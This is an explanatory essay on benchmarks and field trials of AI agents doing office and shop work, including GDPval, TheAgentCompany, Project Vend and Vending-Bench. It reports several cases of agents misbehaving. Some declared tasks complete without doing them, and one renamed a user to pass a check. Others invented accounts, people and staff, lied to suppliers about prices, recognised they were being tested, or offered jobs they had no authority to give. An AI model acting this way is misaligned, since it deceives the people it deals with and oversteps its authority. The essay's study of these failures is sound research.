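*GDPval* includes an experiment on missing information. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context for itself. *GDPval* does not compare this with how professionals handle the same shortened requests, and they might have struggled too. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, another test, APEX-Agents, gives models assignments from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and makes them search a simulated workplace full of files, many of them irrelevant.

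Finding a figure in a set of files is different from noticing that it is missing. Suppose the folder for the 400 boxes contains the order and the bill but no delivery record. A good clerk would phone the warehouse first. GDPval can't reward that, because the model gets one request and must return a finished product. An agent that assumed all the boxes had arrived could produce a well-formatted approval. None of these studies reports how often models make that kind of mistake.

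The evidence about checking is much better. GPT-5 could inspect its own documents as images but seldom did so. Adding instructions to check every page before submitting raised the share of runs in which it inspected its work from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, serious formatting errors in slides fell from 86% of files to 64%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. So some of the gap between the models and the professionals arose because the models weren't prompted to use abilities they already had.

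Checking by people is expensive, and GDPval includes an estimate of how expensive. Suppose that a professional has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, H the time to do the task unaided, and w the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%:

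T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a professional, but someone using it this way would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without it. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the job would have taken about an hour longer than without any help. Even if a model always won, the review would still take 109 minutes, so the whole process could never be more than about 3.6 times as fast. These estimates are crude. The speedup could be larger, since reviewers get quicker with practice and nobody has to redo an entire task to fix a formatting error. But the calculation also ignores the harm from the rare catastrophic error that a reviewer misses.

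Another model could do the checking to save the reviewer's time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The small gap may be misleading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI worker it grades. It describes a fake 3D image from GPT-5.5 that a judge could detect only by opening the project and looking at the geometry. A model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. Hong also found that models prefer their own work, which is another reason for caution.

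Unwritten standards are the hardest of the four to test, because a test requires some agreement on what counts as good. GDPval uses experts' preferences without fitting them to a rubric, so both unwritten standards and personal taste affect the result. The 71% agreement gives a rough idea of how much of their judgment the experts shared. But the researchers deliberately left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, so GDPval mainly captures an occupation's general sense of good work. Epoch's rubrics capture more of one organisation's standard, but only the part its staff managed to write down.

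Models are getting better at following professional conventions, at least partly because of deliberate training. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. But the crowded chart illustrates the limits of training for a whole profession's conventions. Epoch's designer knew what the organisation's readers could absorb at a glance, and Fable 5.1 didn't gain the same judgement from a folder of past graphics.

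## Knowledge that companies do not publish

Epoch could give Fable 5.1 a folder of past graphics, but not the Epoch designer's sense of what readers can take in. Most companies keep even their working files private, so public training text largely lacks them. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this affects what agents can do. In a simulated software firm, built by a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, agents completed a larger share of the programming tasks than of the administrative and financial ones, although many people would find the programming harder.

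### A simulated software firm

The firm has four internal websites, for code (GitLab), office documents (ownCloud), project planning (Plane) and messages (RocketChat). The researchers filled them with data from real software projects and with material they prepared themselves. An agent uses a web browser, a command line and Python. It can also message its colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays these colleagues, using written profiles.

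Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours creating 175 tasks, guided by the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their own experience. In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of the US tax form for research credits. The figures are in the company's files and the official instructions are in a PDF, but the agent must also ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. The agent earns five points if all 16 answers are right and three for consulting the director.

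The scoring gives partial credit but strongly favours finished work:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one project-management task worth eight points, an agent moved the unfinished jobs to the next work cycle, told the people responsible and downloaded the code. It then failed to measure how much of the code the tests covered and never wrote the summary report. It earned four points, for a score of 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25. Seven points would have given only 0.44.

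In results from 2025, the best agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It completed 53 of the 175 tasks (30.3%), and its average score with partial credit was 39.3%.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Completed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 (38%) | 21 (30%) |
| Project management | 28 | 11 (39%) | 12 (43%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 (34%) | 8 (28%) |
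| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |
| Administration | 15 | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

Some failures had little to do with occupational knowledge. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person on RocketChat, so it changed a different user's name to that person's.

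People completed every task to check that it was feasible, but the researchers didn't record how well or how fast those people worked. So the claim that agents struggle with work people find easy depends on the researchers' judgement of what is easy.

### Private data or awkward software

Xu and colleagues propose two reasons for the gap. The first is that developers have concentrated on programming because prominent tests such as SWE-bench measure it. The second is that public data about software is abundant, while administrative and financial records are usually private. Only the second could be about pretraining alone, because the first also covers reinforcement learning and training on recorded agent sessions, which can greatly improve an agent's programming.

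The results by type of task only partly fit the explanation from private data. With Gemini, the agent completed 3 of the 27 administrative and financial tasks and 26 of the 69 software tasks, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But personnel records are also private, and the agent did almost as well on human resources tasks as on software. Data science has plenty of public code and tutorials, yet the agent completed only 2 of the 14 data science tasks. Project management is a weaker counterexample, because open-source projects do much of their planning in public.

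Difficulty using the websites may explain at least as much. The Gemini agent completed 9 of the 70 tasks that required ownCloud and 44 of the 105 that didn't. Its scaffold, OpenHands, read web pages as text and often got stuck on ownCloud's welcome pop-up because it failed to click the "x". An agent that can't open the spreadsheet will fail a finance task however much accounting it has learned. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the clerical tasks needed ownCloud, though filling in forms and spreadsheets is an obvious use for it. They also blame poor communication, but this seems a weaker explanation for the best model, which completed 29% of the tasks that required RocketChat, close to its overall average.

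*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same 175 tasks to test the effect of the interface. An agent could call tools instead of clicking through websites. Each tool performs one operation, such as sending a message. In one condition, the agent had to search more than 18,000 tools for the ones it needed. In another, it received a short list of tools sufficient for the task.

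| Tasks completed (%) | Text browser | Searching for tools | Given the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.6 | 22.9 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| o3 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |

Opus 4.1 completed 50% more tasks once it had the right tools, with no change in its knowledge. The scores in the last column are generous, because a list of the necessary tools also hints at the necessary steps. Still, five of the six models improved even when they had to find the tools themselves. The results aren't broken down by type of task, so it is unclear whether the models improved most on clerical tasks. These seem to be the latest published scores, and none seem to cover models released in 2026, so the table is a poor guide to current agents.

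Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also added tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, which has extensive public documentation. GPT-5 and both Claude models completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a particular resource. No model completed more than one of seven complex tasks, such as repairing a broken application. The models tended to assume the most common cause of a fault, and often didn't check whether their repair had worked. Seven tasks are very few, but the results suggest that plentiful public text isn't enough when a job requires diagnosis.

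Private data could still partly explain the clerical failures. To find out, researchers would have to give the model equally convenient tools for clerical and programming tasks, then vary how much clerical material it trained on. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Supplying the records

If the plant manager had confirmed the December arrangement with the supplier by email, the company could add that email to the agent's files, and the agent would only have to find it.

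*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much difficulty that adds. The study reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, with identifying details removed. Two experts turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, and each expert picked out the relevant files for each task, typically nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then attempted the tasks with either an expert's selection or everything the relevant employee could see, which was 775 files for some jobs.

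The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given the files the experts selected, and 68.0% when given all the files. The difference came from finding the evidence. The agents read the evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with all of them. Once they had read it, they met the criterion about equally often, 82.7% and 84.2% of the time. GDPval mostly doesn't test this search, because its requests come with the files attached.

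The 8.7-point difference is quite uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6. On one task, the agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' selections, although they found the evidence equally often. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed the result on a task by 6.6 points on average, though some of that must be ordinary variation between runs. The choice of what to put in an agent's folder can matter almost as much as a company's decision to prepare one.

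Tests that use real company files are hard to share. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 852 tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench* from recorded workplace sessions, and they kept the data private because the sessions contain internal company content. The best combination of model and scaffold scored 0.663 out of 1 on a checked subset of 120 tasks.

### One memory for many agents

A company's rules may be spread over policies, manuals and old cases that nobody has read in full. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), at the software company SAP Signavio, give the example of an invoice that doesn't match its order. One procedure allows staff to accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, but a separate policy requires every mismatch involving medical equipment to go to compliance. An agent that finds only the first document may wrongly approve an invoice for medical equipment.

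*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes a shared store of rules for all of a company's agents. Software splits company documents into "process atoms", each containing a single rule, the situations it applies to, the reason for it and its source. Staff review every change, and an agent receives only the atoms relevant to its current case. If people repeatedly correct an agent in the same way, the correction can become a proposed new rule. The December arrangement could enter the store this way even if the plant manager had never written it down.

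The first test was small, with nine invented documents containing 11 purchasing rules and ten purchase requests for an agent to approve or refuse. Each setup handled every request four times.

| Correct decisions | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Search over the documents | 70% | 80% |
| Organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

The search picked out passages that resembled the request, so it missed general rules. When an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre (the budget that would pay for them), the agent approved the purchase. The rule that every purchase needs a cost centre was in a finance policy that didn't mention notebooks. The memory caught the missing cost centre. Its own errors were mainly refusals of permitted purchases, because the software had extracted a rule too broadly.

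The researchers wrote the documents, the requests and the correct answers themselves. They didn't test an agent that read all nine documents, because they consider that unrealistic for a large company, but with so few documents it might have done just as well. The 30% in the first row is less surprising, since nobody can guess an invented company's rules from general knowledge of purchasing.

### Asking the staff

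Some of the knowledge a company needs is only in its employees' heads. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, used an agent to collect such knowledge by questioning simulated employees. The agent had to describe a table of company data, including what each column meant. In each simulated company of 20, 75 or 200 people, one employee understood the whole table, and pieces of that knowledge had spread to others according to a mathematical model of infection. The agent started with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy, followed up referrals and criticised its own draft after each conversation.

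The final description mentioned every column, as the test required, in 820 of 864 runs (94.9%). This pass rate doesn't measure how much of the scattered information the agent recovered. The test was also lenient, because the agent knew the column names from the start. When a language model compared the descriptions with the originals, it gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. More impressively, the agent reached the one fully informed employee in only about 30% of runs, so it usually had to assemble its description from several people's partial knowledge.

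GPT-4o mini simulated all of those employees, using a written profile of what each one knew. Real employees forget things, and they may not want to tell software about an arrangement that breaks official policy. In the simulated companies of 200 people, the agent contacted someone 36 times on average to document a single table, which real colleagues might not tolerate. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the agent with real staff at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work, and report encouraging early results.

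### Knowing more than one can tell

Despite the study's title, its simulated employees could state everything they knew. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was interested in knowledge that people can't state. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't explain how. Polanyi argued that they rely on the friend's features without attending to them, because they are focusing on the face as a whole.

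Such knowledge can still leave evidence. Polanyi noted that witnesses who could not describe a face could still assemble a good likeness when police gave them pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. They could not explain how they matched the pictures to their memory. Similarly, the clerk who phones the supplier about the new bank details may be unable to say what was wrong with the email but able to pick suspicious emails out of a pile.

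A model could have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, learned from a perfectly explicit manual, and still lack the clerk's.

Faraj and colleagues (2025) distinguish between knowledge as representation and knowledge as practice. A representation, such as a purchasing rule, can be stored and passed on. Knowledge as practice exists in what people do in a particular setting with particular colleagues. An organisational memory deals with representations. If the clerk's skill is a practice, even a complete log of past decisions might not be enough, because the skill includes noticing that today's case differs from earlier ones.

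### Learning from experts' decisions

A log may still reveal more than the expert can explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring conversations in which a primary school pupil makes a mistake and a novice tutor replies. Expert tutors had written what they would have said instead. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four experts and turned their explanations into a three-step guide for responding to mistakes.

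GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations, with the replies of both novices and experts, and wrote its own guide to how the experts think. For comparison, it wrote another guide without seeing any conversations. GPT-4o then replied to new mistakes with the help of each guide, and graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. Replies based on the guide from the conversations scored 0.246 points higher than those based on the interviews.

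In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored maths wrote the replies. The table shows how much lower their replies scored than the experts' replies to the same mistakes, averaged over usefulness and care.

| Guide the novices received | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
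| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The last group scored about as well as the experts, and 0.517 points higher than the novices who used the interview-based guide. Most of that advantage came from care, where the last group scored 0.818 points higher than those novices. The two groups did not clearly differ in usefulness.

Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the model put into words what the experts hadn't. That seems too strong, because the experts had evidently been able to express this knowledge. The interview-based guide did mention encouraging the pupil, but only as one of ten strategies to choose from, which made it easy to overlook. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement. GPT-4o might also favour replies that follow its own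 advice, although the researchers report similar findings with other models.

When GPT-4o wrote its guide without the conversations, it had to rely on its training, and the guide did about as well as the one from the interviews. That is respectable, but the further improvement came from the 320 records of what experts did, and a company would have to supply such records itself. The study therefore doesn't show that pretraining had already given GPT-4o the experts' skill.

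Tutoring by text is also a favourable case, because the record contains both the pupil's mistake and the whole reply. The clerk's employer could try something similar by pairing suppliers' old emails with a note of which ones led to a phone call. A model might find a pattern that the clerk never noticed. This would not work if the clerk's suspicion came from the supplier's tone of voice, because the emails don't record it.

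### Restarting a chip factory

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts its progress, disagree about a much harder case, in which AI systems would have to restart chip factories with textbooks and the existing machines but without the people who run them now. Lee doubts they could, because so much of the necessary skill belongs to the workers. Cotra replies that AI systems could train on the tasks themselves as well as on writing about them, and that they could learn quickly by trial and error.

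Cotra's reply about training doesn't depend on complete textbooks, but it does require somewhere for the AI systems to practise. A simulated factory contains only the faults its builders knew to include, so the systems might have to train on real production lines, preferably while experienced workers were still there to correct them.

Recent experiments offer mixed evidence about learning by trial. In *EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), robot agents built and revised a library of procedures for using tools, without any change to the model's weights. Practice in the real world raised their success on long tasks from 20% to between 80% and 100%, depending on the task. Practicing in simulation first reduced the number of real attempts they needed to learn short skills.

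*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents on 800 simulated household tasks, all of which the same model had failed three times without any accumulated experience. The agents learned to complete some of these tasks but showed no sustained improvement on tasks they hadn't practised, and one model got worse at those.

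If chip-making is more like the household tasks, AI systems would have to work through a factory's faults almost one at a time. Each attempt would also be slow, since a batch of advanced chips takes weeks or months to produce, and a mistake in an early step may not show up until the finished chips are tested. Running many experiments at once would help, but the number of working machines would limit how many could run, however fast the AI systems could think.

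## From knowing business to running a shop

Running a small shop takes far less unwritten skill than making computer chips. A shopkeeper buys goods, charges more than they cost and reorders before they run out. Many books and websites explain how to do this, and language models can too. But when Anthropic had Claude run a business selling snacks from a fridge in 2025, the business lost money.

### Picking the best response

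Some employers screen applicants with situational judgement tests. Each question describes a problem at work, such as a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, and lists several responses to choose from or rate. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave an established test of this kind to five chatbots and 276 people (*Large Language Models Can Outperform Humans in Social Situational Judgments*, 2024). Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and a third chatbot did significantly better than the people.

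An earlier test with a business-school exam gave a similar result. In January 2023, Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School marked ChatGPT's answers to the final exam of an operations management course and thought they deserved a B or B−. The explanations were good, but the model made mistakes in some simple arithmetic. Models have improved a lot since then, so if a current one runs a shop badly, a lack of textbook knowledge is probably not the reason.

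When a test lists possible responses, whoever wrote the list has already noticed the problem and thought of a good solution, so the candidate doesn't have to. Nor does the candidate have to carry out the chosen response, remember it the following week, or defend it to a customer who wants something else. Newer tests such as *CEO-Bench* (2026), a management simulation, are meant to cover more of this, because an agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

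### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, first published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, and nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius.

Claudius had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, change the checkout prices and talk on Slack to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius didn't know this. The full history of the business was too long for the model to read at once, so it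 had tools for keeping notes, such as on cash flow.

Claudius did some of the work well, such as quickly finding two suppliers when asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. But the shop's net worth fell over the month, most steeply after Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

None of the sums was difficult. Suppose a can of soda costs the shop $1.35 and sells for $2.00:

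profit at full price = 2.00 − 1.35 = $0.65

profit after a 25% discount = 0.75 × 2.00 − 1.35 = $0.15

The discount cuts the price by a quarter but the profit by 77%, so the shop would have to sell more than four times as many cans to earn the same profit. Selling a single item for $65 below cost would cancel out the profit on 100 full-price cans. Any recent model can do these calculations when asked, but Claudius had to do them unprompted every time a customer wanted something.

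### Why Claudius lost money

One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes would cost. It had almost certainly learned that a shop should charge more than it pays, but it didn't have the cost of the cubes, which it could have looked up.

A later incident gives better evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines run by agents. One agent, a Claude 4 Sonnet, announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck. Someone then asked whether the offer was financially viable. The question contained no new facts about cars or prices, but the agent estimated the cost of the goods at $493,345, against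 revenue of $40. It warned Andon Labs of possible insolvency and eventually cancelled the orders.

The discounts are harder to explain. Claudius handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them on Slack, and gave some items away. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

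Claudius could state the right policy but didn't keep to it. It may have lost track of the decision, since it could see only part of its history, and Anthropic names memory as a substantial problem. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs found that its agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. This favours the helpfulness explanation, because a permanent instruction should have solved the problem if memory were the only cause. Reminding the agents of their profit goal did help, so the tendency could be changed.

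Helpfulness is a much weaker explanation for the missed opportunities. A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned about $85 before delivery costs, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer mentioned that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. In both cases the customer gave Claudius the most important fact, and Claudius didn't act on it. A chatbot with no shop to run might reasonably have given the same polite reply about the Irn-Bru, so conversational habits may have been partly responsible. This is a guess, because Anthropic didn't rerun the exchange with different instructions.

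Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist. Later it described a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who didn't exist either, and said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The model seems to have made up a plausible Venmo account because it lacked a real one, but when it claimed to be human, it seems to have lost track of its situation more generally.

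Another fabrication recorded by Andon Labs shows how knowledge of business can make matters worse. A customer asked an agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b who made sure that prices were fair. The agent had no colleagues, but it described a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst, and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. When the customer asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none and shouldn't fabricate any, and then it made up four. The model used a sound idea of how companies control prices to satisfy the customer with a false answer.

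### New models, tools and rules

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) appeared in December. Claudius now had revised instructions and ran first on Claude Sonnet 4, then on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. A second agent designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. A third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and deciding on financial requests.

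Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and some of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Anthropic doubts that Cash helped the business at all.

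Anthropic gives more credit to mandatory procedures. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius now had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but they were more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which helps employees avoid familiar mistakes. Claude could presumably have written such a checklist on the first day. The improvement came from making it follow one, which supports the view that the original Claudius knew how to price goods but didn't do it consistently.

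The evidence doesn't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic adjusted the system throughout and acknowledges no clean boundary between the phases. The procedures depended on the new research tools, and a better model would probably have used the tools better anyway. Some changes had nothing to do with Claudius's abilities. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from engraved tungsten, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, for similar customers to separate these effects.

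The agents still made mistakes in new situations. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash enthusiastically drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, then cancelled the plan when another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. The law is a popular piece of trivia, so Claude might well have described it correctly if asked about it by name. But the engineer described a situation without naming the law, so the model had to recall it unprompted. Like the models trained on invented biographies, Claude may have been unable to recall the name from the details, but nobody seems to have tested this.

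Similarly, when an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to outwit both versions of the system. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's shop began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Few customers would try this hard to bankrupt a shop, but one that stays profitable only while its customers behave well isn't ready to run by itself.

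### A simulated vending machine

Before Project Vend began, Andon Labs had built a simulation that could repeat the same month with different models, which an office shop can't do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and has a second agent fill the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines sales from each product's usual price, its normal sales and how strongly customers react to price changes, with adjustments for the weather, season and day of the week.

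Selling four cans a day at a profit of 65 cents each would cover the fee. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for five hours.

| Player | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
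| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

In its best run, Claude kept track of each product's sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The two runs used the same weights, so whatever Claude had learned about retail in pretraining was available in both.

The worst runs usually went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent ordered the machine to be filled that morning, which failed because the goods would not arrive until later in the day. A person would have checked again that afternoon, but the agents often looked for a more dramatic explanation. Claude decided the business had collapsed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

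An agent that pays for all 400 boxes because, according to the order, they should have arrived would make much the same mistake. The problem is the agent's belief that the delivery has already happened, not the rule about checking deliveries.

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because their memory filled up. Each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, there was almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. These comparisons are rough, with only five runs per setting, but they suggest that the agents failed mainly by misjudging their current situation and then basing later decisions on the mistake.

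### A full year with dishonest suppliers

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but runs for a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, as its instructions state.

By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best average, at $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares it with several other recent models:

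| Model | Average balance after a year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

Reliability has improved along with the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could more than quadruple its money in one run and sell nothing in another, while Astra's ± margin is only about 7% of its average. Opus 5 varies more, at ± $2,094. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices by haggling or finding other suppliers.

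The models could still earn much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's result. Because the estimate assumes a strong strategy, it doesn't show that an ordinary shopkeeper would do better than Astra.

Training a model as an assistant evidently doesn't always make it a pushover, at least when it is told that only money counts. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, refuses refunds to customers and lies to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. The earlier GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda at $2.40 each.

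Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie, rather than a lapse of memory, only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Researchers could apply the same test to Claudius's broken promises about discounts by checking whether its earlier decision was still visible when it offered the next code.

The scores are an imperfect measure of business skill because they may also reflect a model's willingness to deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than its predecessors. Honesty does not necessarily reduce earnings, however, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest score and Andon Labs has never caught it lying.

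新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, recognised the test and recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, haggled weakly, and finished 12th.

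Contamination normally raises scores, and knowing the formula for demand should help a shopkeeper, but Fable 5.2 seems to have gained little from it. Its suspicion may not have caused the poor result, since Fable 5.1 had also done badly. The ranking contrasts sharply with Epoch's tests of office work, where Fable 5.2 came well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Researchers have built many similar simulations. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers vending operations at several sites, lists others for a supermarket, a cross-border shop and groups of online stores that share a warehouse. It notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so one of the listed tests, Business Arena, attributes gains and losses to particular actions. This could show, for instance, whether an agent lost its money through one very bad deal or by setting hundreds of prices slightly too low.

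### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. The shop sells goods including snacks, candles and books. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna runs on a Claude model and received $100,000, a corporate credit card and responsibility for two human employees. The lease lasts three years and costs $7,500 a month.

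Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed the applicants and hired painters for the interior. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekend hours, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The shop was then about $13,000 down, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even.

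That figure depends on what "earn" means. Rent is about $250 a day. If Luna meant $500 of sales, and the goods cost half their selling price, rent would take the rest and leave nothing for wages. If it meant $500 after paying for the goods, the $250 left after rent might just about cover the staff. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, though the founders thought this unlikely.

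In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report of an AI-run shop with no customers that was losing money fast. One visit can't establish how busy the shop usually is, and a human manager might also struggle to pay the rent by selling candles. The founders say they opened the shop to study the agent, and they haven't run a comparable shop with a human manager.

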